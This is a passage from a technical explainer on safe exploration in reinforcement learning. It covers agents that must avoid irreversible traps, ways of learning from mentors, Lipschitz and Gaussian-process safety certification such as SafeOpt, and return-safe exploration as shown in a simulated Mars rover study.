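so exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. One more attempt is then worth at most

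$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Action 0 gives the agent no new information, so the comparison comes out the same at every later step and the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 began to pay at step 101, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its existence.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop like this, given what happens to agents that never stop. Whether it is reasonable in a particular case depends on the probabilities the agent started with. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to a world where any departure from one chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows that policy, this world looks exactly like the others, so no observation lowers its probability.

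Suppose a rover earns 0.01 per step by driving in a circle and believes with probability 0.995 that leaving the circle means zero reward forever. Leaving is worth at most 0.005, even if the alternative is perfect, so the rover drives in a circle indefinitely. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such an agent explores only if its expected payoff falls below a level fixed in advance. Its caution protects it if the danger is real and needlessly keeps it in the circle if not, and it cannot find out which is true.

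### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask which action to take. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can avoid the fatal trial by asking one question of a mentor who knows the answer. The mentor needs to know a safe action in each situation but need not recognize every dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues think this matters in complex environments, where people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them, and might not recognize the danger if they saw such a sequence begin.

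Their own agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor. It assigns probabilities to computable environments and to possible policies of the mentor. At most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward under these beliefs. At the others the mentor acts, and Mentee watches. The chance of handing over depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from watching. For a stretch of experience $h'$ after the history $h$, the information gained is

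$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi \mid hh') \log \frac{w(\nu,\pi \mid hh')}{w(\nu,\pi \mid h)},$$

where $w(\nu,\pi \mid h)$ is the probability Mentee gives to environment $\nu$ and mentor policy $\pi$ after $h$. The sum is large if the new experience would change Mentee's beliefs a lot.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor tends to zero. By then its predictions about the mentor's policy and its own are accurate. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would predict this and change its behaviour, so its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among those Mentee considers, and that rewards in the distant future carry little weight.

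In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and asked it to act on only 6.7 percent of steps. Three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used posterior sampling, explored until they fell into traps.

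Mentee's guarantee has two gaps. It compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current state, so it still holds if Mentee is in a trap where the mentor could do no better. Cohen and colleagues also warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the second gap. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. If an event has never happened, the agent cannot rule out a world where it brings $-L$ forever, just as an asymptotically optimal agent cannot rule out one where it brings paradise. If the agent gives this disaster probability $q$, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. A mentor takes over whenever the value falls to −1 or below, which happens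 by the time $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, or about two in a million if $L$ is one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if $L$ is large enough, the agent never chooses the action that first brings about a given event. Only a mentor can do that. The necessary $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event, so the protection covers only events with a simple description. The protection also stops the agent from causing harmless new events, including any simply described success that no mentor could achieve. The agent is not computable, and it is safe only if mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over partway through something the agent began.

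The agent also hands control to its mentors at random to learn from them, and its shortfall against the best mentor then grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Like Mentee's guarantee, this one measures performance from the agent's current position. A random handover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and later handovers last longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule has a mentor acting on about 70 percent of steps around step one million and about 26 percent around step one billion.

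### Regret that counts the trap

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy from the very beginning, so a fall into a trap counts in full. The agent can either act or delegate the step to the mentor. In every state, the mentor must satisfy two conditions:

- It never takes an action that lowers what the agent can achieve in the long run.
- It takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some $\varepsilon$.

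The second condition is weak, since $\varepsilon$ can be one in a hundred. If no action is dangerous, a mentor that acts at random satisfies both conditions.

The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each of which combines a transition model with a policy for the mentor. It uses posterior sampling to pick a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on the list. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state, the agent delegates to the mentor. An action that passes the check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because this mentor never takes unsafe actions. The remaining risk comes from a rule that deletes hypotheses with very low probability, which could include the true one.

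Kosoy measures the length of the task by $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of this length, and the number of delegations as the 1/4 power. For a length of one million, with constants dropped, regret is about 32,000 and the agent delegates about 32 times. Unlike Mentee, this agent is certain to approach the performance of the best policy, even with a mediocre mentor.

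However, the bound grows with the number of hypotheses $N$ as $N^{3/2}$. With ten hypotheses, four actions and a mentor that finds the best action one time in ten, it exceeds the largest possible regret for tasks shorter than about 32 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, so an agent could ask about every state on a long enough run. A robot with a camera will probably never see exactly the same image twice, so it has to decide whether an answer it got in one state applies to another.

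### When the agent has to keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this decision in a model where the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. At each step the agent sees an input $x$ and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ does not cause a catastrophe at step $t$, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

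They assume that an answer about one input is nearly as good for a similar one, which they call local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, there is a constant $L$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x' \rVert.$$

The left side is the change in risk if the agent, faced with $x$, does what the mentor would do in $x'$.

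This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help tends to zero, then in the worst case the probability of catastrophe tends to 1, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it. They prove this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action in one section reveals nothing about the safe action in the next, so an agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked.

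In a run of a million steps with inputs spread evenly over the interval, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question. The agent guesses wrong in about half of these, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of reaching the end to about 1 in 77,000. Knowing all the inputs in advance would not help, because the agent would still not know the right actions.

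The worst case depends on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily irregular, so Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes for a far obstacle but not for a near one. In the worst-case construction, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

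For classes with a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that inputs do not concentrate too heavily in small regions. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's tends to zero as the run gets longer, as does the share of steps on which it asks a question. They left open whether an agent could also achieve high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets.

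### High reward with fewer and fewer questions

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues answers this question for MDPs with infinitely many states, where some moves are irreversible and the agent is never reset. Regret is what the mentor would have earned on its own path from the start minus what the agent earns on its path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is $T-1$. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible.

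At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It proposes an action, based on the policies in the known class that have agreed best with the mentor so far.
2. It looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor chose this same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state, the agent asks and does what the mentor says. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
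4. It also asks at random, with probability $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ at each step, to improve later proposals.

The random questions keep the number of wrong actions down to about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$. The check for familiarity limits the harm from each of them to about $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state. Multiplying the two gives a total extra risk of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. If the agent's path parts from the mentor's, the agent may lose up to 1 at every remaining step, so the regret is at most about $T$ times this risk. Both the regret and the number of questions are therefore of order

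$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The assumptions are the same as in the earlier paper, except that local generalization now applies to the transition model. Taking the action that the mentor would choose in a similar state must only slightly change the probabilities of where the agent ends up. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry about the same risk. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the state description must place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the constant $L$, but it must be able to measure the distance to the nearest familiar state without error. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The agent must also observe the state completely and know the class that contains the mentor's policy.

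The exponent is below 1 for every $n$, so the share of steps with a question does tend to zero. In high dimensions it falls extremely slowly, and Plaut and colleagues themselves call the bounds "only barely sublinear". With constants dropped, the share is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$:

| Dimensions $n$ | Share of steps with a question at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | Length of run at which the share falls to 10 percent |
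|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | $10^4$ steps |
| 2 | 10 percent | $10^6$ steps |
| 10 | 53 percent | $10^{22}$ steps |
| 100 | 93 percent | $10^{202}$ steps |

In ten dimensions and over a million steps, the agent asks roughly 534,000 questions. The random questions alone add up to that number, so it isn't the result of a loose bound. The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe is 53 percent, which is a weak guarantee over this many steps. The agent also asks about unfamiliar states, and the number of these questions can grow as the $n$th power of the distance between the farthest states it visits. If that distance doubles in ten dimensions, this part of the bound rises by a factor of 1,024.

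Plaut and colleagues expect that data recorded before the agent starts could reduce these numbers considerably, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering questions. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in 2012, for infinite MDPs in which agents can recover from every mistake. So the slow rate comes largely from learning in a continuous space with many dimensions. An agent in a world without traps would face it too, though it would not need a mentor.

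## How can an agent learn that an action is safe without trying it?

An agent without a mentor has to judge an untried action from its experience of other actions, which is impossible without some prior knowledge. Nearly every method supplies this knowledge through two assumptions. The first is that the agent starts with a safe seed, a set of states, actions or policies already known to be safe. The second, called regularity, is that similar states or actions have similar safety. With both, the agent can gradually extend what it knows to be safe, starting from the seed.

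### A limit on how fast safety can change

In the simplest setting, the agent doesn't have to travel between states, so it can try any option at any time. For example, a crane might be able to set down a heavy instrument anywhere along a straight line and lift it off again. The safety margin $q(x)$ is the extra weight the ground at position $x$ could bear, and it must not be negative where the crane sets the instrument down. The agent knows that the starting point is safe, and can measure the margin only at positions it tries.

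The most direct regularity assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steeply the margin can change:

$$|q(x)-q(x')| \le L\,d(x,x').$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two positions and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. Let $L$ be 1 per metre. If the agent measures a margin of 3 ± 0.5 at the start, the true value is at least 2.5. The margin can't reach zero within the next 2.5 metres, so the agent can certify all of that ground without touching it. It then measures at the edge of the certified stretch, and again at the new edge:

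| Position | Measured margin | Lowest possible margin | Ground certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 m |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 m |
| 4.0 m | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 m |

The certified stretch is a pessimistic set, because it contains only positions that are safe even if every unknown margin takes its worst plausible value. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) also uses an optimistic set, which contains the positions the agent might still be able to certify. After the first measurement, the margin at 2.5 metres could be anything from 0 to 6. If it were 6, a measurement there would certify the ground up to 8.5 metres, so the optimistic set extends at least that far. Measuring at the edge is useful because the agent knows little about the margin there and a high value would certify new ground, whereas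 another measurement at the start could extend the certified stretch to 3.5 metres at most.

Suppose the true margin falls by 0.4 per metre, reaches zero at 7.5 metres, stays negative for one metre and is positive again from 8.5 metres on. If the readings keep matching the true values, each new measurement lets the agent advance 40 percent of the remaining distance to 6.25 metres. At 6.25 metres the true margin is 0.5, equal to the measurement error, so the agent cannot certify any point beyond it as safe. If the error is random, the agent can reduce it by repeating measurements and get closer to 7.5 metres.

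The agent can never certify the safe ground beyond the gap. The margin is zero at 7.5 metres, where the gap begins, and changes by at most 1 per metre, so at a point $d$ metres before the gap it is at most $d$. From a measurement there, the agent can certify at most the next $d$ metres, which only reach the edge of the gap. The crane could easily swing across, but the agent cannot tell from its safe measurements whether the gap is one metre wide or never ends.

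Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, state this limit for any set of options. If the agent can measure the margin to within $\varepsilon$, then from a safe set $S$ it can certify at most

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : q(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge 0 \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Repeating this step from the safe seed until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set. No algorithm with the same information can certify an option outside this set, so Sui and colleagues compare their agent with the best option inside it rather than the best safe option overall. In the example, a second seed beyond the gap would remove the obstacle. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) takes a similar approach but requires a richer seed, from which its algorithm can reach the best safe option.

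### Gaussian processes and SafeOpt

A Lipschitz constant only limits how steeply a function can change. A Gaussian process gives a fuller description, because it is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated. A common kernel sets the correlation at distance $d$ to $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After each measurement, the agent updates the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of the function's value at every point.

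Suppose the agent takes one measurement whose noise variance is 1 percent of the function's initial variance. The standard deviation at that point falls to 10 percent of its original value. It falls only to 48 percent half a length scale away, 80 percent at one length scale, and 99 percent at two, so the agent learns almost nothing about the function at that distance.

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, combines this model with a Lipschitz constant. It looks for the option with the highest value, and an option is safe if its value is above a threshold. In each round, it does the following:

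1. It computes a confidence interval $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$ for every option and intersects it with the earlier intervals, so that the bounds never loosen.
2. It certifies every option that is close enough to a certified one, using the lower bound and the Lipschitz constant as in the crane example.
3. Among the certified options, it identifies those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the certified set if their value turned out to be high.
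4. It tries the most uncertain of these options.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable safe set. The proof requires the confidence intervals to contain the true function everywhere and in every round, so the multiplier $\beta$ must be large enough. In the original theorem, $\beta^2$ is at least $300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information $t$ measurements can reveal about the function. In round 100, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the interval extends 363 standard deviations on each side of the mean, which is so wide that an agent could certify almost nothing as safe.

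Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that always takes the most promising certified option. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never measured the unattractive options at the edge of the certified set. An agent therefore has to try some options only to learn whether others are safe. SafeOpt may try more of these than the task requires, because it expands the certified set in every direction. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that this includes directions known to be inferior. Turchetta and colleagues avoid some of these measurements by letting an ordinary algorithm propose an option from the optimistic set. The agent then measures options in the pessimistic set until it has either certified the proposal or ruled it out.

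In a test on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, the algorithms chose among electrode configurations, and bad ones are often painful. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon chose a configuration whose muscle response fell below the safety threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable safe set without such early violations.

### When the agent does not know where an action leads

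In an MDP, the agent also needs to know where an untried action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) applies the Lipschitz assumption to transitions, in worlds where an action from the same state always has the same outcome. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1.2, meaning that an action's outcomes from two states are at most 1.2 times as far apart as the states. If the action took the agent to a point $P$ from a state half a metre from its current one, then from the current state it will lead somewhere within 0.6 metres of $P$. Each observed transition gives a circle of possible outcomes, and the true outcome must lie where all the circles overlap. The agent may take the action if every point in the overlap is safe.

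If outcomes are random, seeing an action's result once doesn't rule out other results. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter introduce Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm for random and unknown transitions. They compare it to learning to walk a tightrope on a wire a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. A fall from the low wire is harmless, but each step has nearly the same chance of going wrong as on the high one.

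The agent receives two pieces of prior knowledge. An analogy function $\alpha$ matches each outcome on the high wire with the equivalent outcome on the low one. A distance $\Delta$ limits how much the probabilities can differ:

$$\sum_{s'} \left|P(s' \mid s,a) - P(\alpha(s') \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\right| \le \Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big).$$

Here $(s,a)$ is the untried state and action, and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ is the safe substitute. The agent estimates the probabilities for the substitute from repeated trials and applies them to $(s,a)$, adding $\Delta$ to the margin of error.

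To certify an action as safe, the agent must know every outcome that can occur, including rare ones. No finite number of trials can rule out an outcome whose probability may be arbitrarily small, so ASE assumes a known lower bound $\tau$ on the probability of every possible outcome. It can then certify an action once the margin of error is below $\tau/2$. With 10 states, $\tau = 0.1$ and a 0.1 percent chance of error per estimate, this takes about 11,000 trials of the substitute if the analogy is exact. If $\Delta$ is $\tau/4$, the most that the theorem allows, it takes about 44,000.

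ASE computes the best route to its goal under optimistic assumptions about the transitions. If the route lies within the certified safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent finds the uncertified actions that the route requires at the edge of the set, and practises safe substitutes only for those actions and the ones it would need to get back.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous squares and in a simple platform game. In the game, actions were analogous if they were taken on the same surface and in states that differed only in horizontal position. ASE entered no unsafe states in either environment. Three ordinary explorers used the same analogies to learn faster but not to stay safe. They entered an average of 85 to 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and 83 to 768 in the game. The designers supplied the analogies, and in a real environment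 an incorrect one could be fatal. If two patches of ground look alike but only one is icy, practice on the dry patch would lead the agent to judge a jump safe when it cannot make it.

### What happens if the smoothness assumption is wrong?

In ordinary exploration, an agent that assumes too much regularity loses reward until it corrects the mistake with new data. A safe explorer may discover the mistake only by having an accident. If the margin in the crane example actually falls by 2 per metre, the ground becomes unsafe 1.5 metres from the start. The agent, which assumes the margin falls by at most 1 per metre, still certifies the first 2.5 metres. It then sets the instrument down at the far edge of that stretch, where the margin is −2.

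Assuming too large a constant causes no accidents but can stop exploration. Suppose the crane can use only positions one metre apart and the agent assumes that the margin can fall by 5 per metre. From its first measurement, the agent can certify only half a metre as safe, and even an exact measurement would let it certify only 0.6 metres. It therefore never leaves the start, although the ground is safe for 7.5 metres.

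A wrong kernel causes similar problems. An agent that assumes twice the true length scale calculates a standard deviation of 48 percent at a point where the correct figure is 80 percent, so its interval is 40 percent too narrow. Even with the right kernel, SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the function's norm, because the valid formulas for $\beta$ contain it. This norm is measured in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions that the kernel defines, and it is larger for functions that vary more sharply than is typical for the kernel.

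Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect of getting these quantities wrong. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with a norm of 10:

| Setting | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at $\beta=2$ | 2,862 |
| Valid formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Valid formula with the true norm | 0 |

The permitted failure rate in the last two cases was 1 percent, or 100 runs. In the formula that Fiedler and colleagues used, $\beta$ is always larger than the norm, so it should have been above 10, not 2. They also checked 100 random functions, and intervals with $\beta=2$ missed part of the function in 27 percent of trials on average. The rate varied widely between functions, so success on one is weak evidence that the setting is safe for another.

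All the implementations Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a heuristic multiplier. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), most practical applications still fix $\beta$ at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce cautious behaviour. The review also cites a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which misspecified Gaussian process settings led to safety violations. Many later researchers fixed these settings in advance, but the review notes that it isn't always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

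### Can safe data reveal the right constant?

If exact measurements at two safe points one metre apart differ by 1.5, the agent can tell that a Lipschitz constant of 1 per metre is too small. But it can't confirm from any amount of safe data that a constant is large enough, because the steepest change may lie where it has not been. Fiedler and colleagues reject the usual ways of estimating the constant for this purpose, because those methods need measurements that would already have to be safe.

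The safe region may also be smoother than the unsafe region. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect sharp changes to occur in unsafe areas. They give the example of a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by $a$ at each step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if $a$ is 0.9999, and grown by about the same factor if $a$ is 1.0001. An agent that has tried only values well below 1 would have no evidence of how abruptly the behaviour changes near 1.

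One response is to base safety on constants that engineers can interpret. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, a version of SafeOpt that uses the Gaussian process only to decide what to measure. As in the crane example, it certifies options as safe using a measurement, a limit on the measurement error and a Lipschitz constant. If the error limit and the Lipschitz constant are correct, every option it tries is certain to be safe, even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong. An engineer may know how fast a temperature or a load can change, but nobody has a practical way to derive an RKHS norm from that knowledge. However, there is no proof that LoSBO explores enough, and the 2026 review warns that finding a valid Lipschitz constant is "not trivial" and suggests using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

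Tokmak and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses a value near the top of their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 artificial functions, it underestimated the norm only twice. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when the assumed norm was set to 1 and didn't find the optimum in the available time when it was set to 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a violation.

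This guarantee depends on the true function's norm behaving like another random draw from the distribution of the generated functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior assumption about the function. Safe data can update the estimate, but they can't show that the generator produces functions as rough as the true one.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. The user specifies a way to generate random functions, which may include sudden jumps, and the algorithm uses the highest and lowest values of the generated functions at each point as its bounds. The bounds can represent a cliff edge, which no Lipschitz constant can. They are valid only if the true function could have come from the same generator, so a user who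 doesn't expect cliffs may still leave them out.

Another approach widens the intervals when they prove too narrow. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that raises $\beta$ when the share of unsafe trials exceeds a chosen rate. The method doesn't need the correct constant at the start, but a permitted rate of 5 percent allows ten unsafe trials in 200. The agent learns about the constant by violating the constraint, which is acceptable when a violation means recommending a film the user dislikes, but not when it destroys the agent.

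## Why must the agent be able to get back to places it knows are safe?

The crane in the last section could lift its instrument off one spot and set it down at any other. A rover has to drive between the places it measures, so it needs both proof that the next square is safe and a safe route out of that square.

### A safe square with no safe exit

Checking each step against the constraint doesn't keep the rover out of the pit. Suppose the constraint forbids trying to climb more than one level at a time, because that can damage the rover. If every square around the pit is two levels higher, the rover can enter safely, but every move out violates the constraint. To obey it, the rover has to stay in the pit until its power runs out.

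Checking that the next square has a safe exit would rule out this pit, but not a crater with a wide floor, where the rover could drive around safely without ever finding a way out. The rover has to check that there is a safe route from the next square to a place it already knows it can leave.

In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel turned this into a rule. A move is safe if the part of the map the rover has seen guarantees a route back to the square it is leaving. The route can be indirect, so the rover may drop two levels if it can already see a gentler way back. As it sees more of the map, moves that the rule used to forbid can become safe.

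### Ready for recall

This rule demands certainty, which few physical systems can offer, because there is nearly always a small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks them. In their 2012 paper, Moldovan and Abbeel therefore ask only for a high probability of return. The agent leaves a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a random time $T$, when somebody recalls it. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

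$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_o \text{ until } T, \text{ then } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $P$ is a possible transition model and $\beta$ is the agent's belief, which gives each model a probability. If a helicopter that is learning to fly uses only 0.98-safe policies, it can land safely with at least 98 percent probability when the experimenters call it back, perhaps because fuel is running low.

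The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so for $\gamma = 0.99$ it comes after about 100 steps on average. Because the condition averages over recall times, a plan can meet it and still lead into a distant trap. For example, a plan that enters a trap at step 390 counts as 0.98-safe, since the recall comes before that step with probability $1-0.99^{390}$, or 98 percent. However, the agent replans after every step, and the same plan fails the condition once the trap is closer.

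The definition applies to policies because a list of safe states would not be enough. Suppose the rover has a 1 percent chance of sliding off a loose slope each time it crosses. If it crosses once and comes back, it has a 98 percent chance of surviving, so that policy is 0.98-safe. A policy of crossing the same slope 100 times is not 0.98-safe, because the rover's chance of surviving falls to 37 percent.

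### One way home for every plausible map

The return policy has to work even though the agent doesn't know which model is correct. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, the agent can go from its start $S$ to a state $B$, and it considers two models equally likely. The way back from $B$ leads through $U$ in one model and through $L$ in the other. Suppose the wrong choice is a dead end. A way back exists in both models, so the trip would count as perfectly safe under a rule that only required one to exist. But the agent has to choose at $B$ without knowing which model is correct, so whichever way it goes, it has a 50 percent chance of being stranded.

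The definition avoids this mistake by requiring the agent to choose one return policy and then averaging that policy's success over all the models. A single policy can still succeed on both maps if the agent can see from $B$ which way is open.

Planning with an average of the possible models is also unsafe. Suppose the way home includes a slope that the rover either can or cannot climb, with equal probability. The average model represents this uncertainty as an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. But the real slope does not change between attempts, so a rover that fails once will fail every time.

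### Planning the way back first

Checking exactly whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that an agent can compute efficiently. They keep the average transition model, $p$, but charge a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

This adds up, over all outcomes, the expected shortfall of the true probability below its average. Because the chance of getting home is at most 1, a shortfall in an outcome's probability can reduce that chance by no more than the shortfall. Subtracting the shortfalls therefore gives a lower bound on the true chance of return.

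The agent then plans in two steps:

1. **Find the return policy.** It solves an ordinary MDP with the average transitions, in which reaching home earns 1 and every action before that earns $\sigma$, which is never positive. The value $v(s)$ of the best policy is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from $s$.
2. **Explore under the constraint.** Among the policies that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \ge \delta,$$

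it chooses the one with the highest expected reward plus exploration bonus. The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall comes at step $t$.

The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it sees, and plans again, treating its new state as home. The method works with any exploration algorithm that uses bonuses, including R-MAX. The best policy under a constraint may choose between actions at random, so the rover sometimes wandered inefficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel solved this by having it take the safest action the policy proposed.

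If the rover can climb the slope with probability $q$, the correction applies a penalty of $2q(1-q)$ per attempt. In the average model the rover needs $1/q$ attempts on average, so the total penalty is $2(1-q)$, twice the true risk. For $q = 0.8$, the chance of return is 100 percent under the average model alone and 60 percent under the corrected model, while the true chance is 80 percent. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in a grid world where one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way home. Their rover avoided this risk at $\delta = 1$ but took it at a lower safety level.

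### Caution uncovers more of Mars

The Mars simulation covered an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover began with a height map made from orbit and refined it with its own measurements, which were more precise at close range. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and measured the reduction in the entropy of the height map, which is the amount of uncertainty about the terrain that the rover removed:

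| Explorer | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.98$ | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| $\delta = 0.90$ | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| $\delta = 0.70$ | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety rule | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Even the most cautious of these rovers learned more than twice as much as the one without a safety rule, which got stuck in a crater. A stuck rover learns almost nothing more, however many steps it has left. Ignoring safety therefore makes exploration less effective as well as more dangerous where there are traps. Moldovan and Abbeel saw the same effect in hundreds of randomly generated grid worlds, where the safety rule increased the share of squares the rover uncovered.

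More caution does not always help. The rover learned more as the required level of safety fell from 0.98 to 0.70, and at $\delta = 1$ safe exploration was impossible on this terrain. The correction for uncertainty was essential. When Moldovan and Abbeel imposed a level of 0.98 using only the average model, the rover did as badly as with no safety rule.

The safety level applies to each plan separately, not to the whole run. If ten plans each carried the maximum allowed risk, and those risks were independent, the rover would have an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten at $\delta = 0.98$, but only a 3 percent chance at $\delta = 0.70$. Most plans probably carry much less risk than the limit, but the results come from a single patch of terrain and do not establish how often a rover at 0.70 would get stuck.

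In an MDP that the agent knows to be communicating, every policy is $\delta$-safe for any $\delta$, so the constraint rules out none of them. An agent that suspects there may be traps has to give up some exploration to be cautious, even if there are no traps.

### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and returnable

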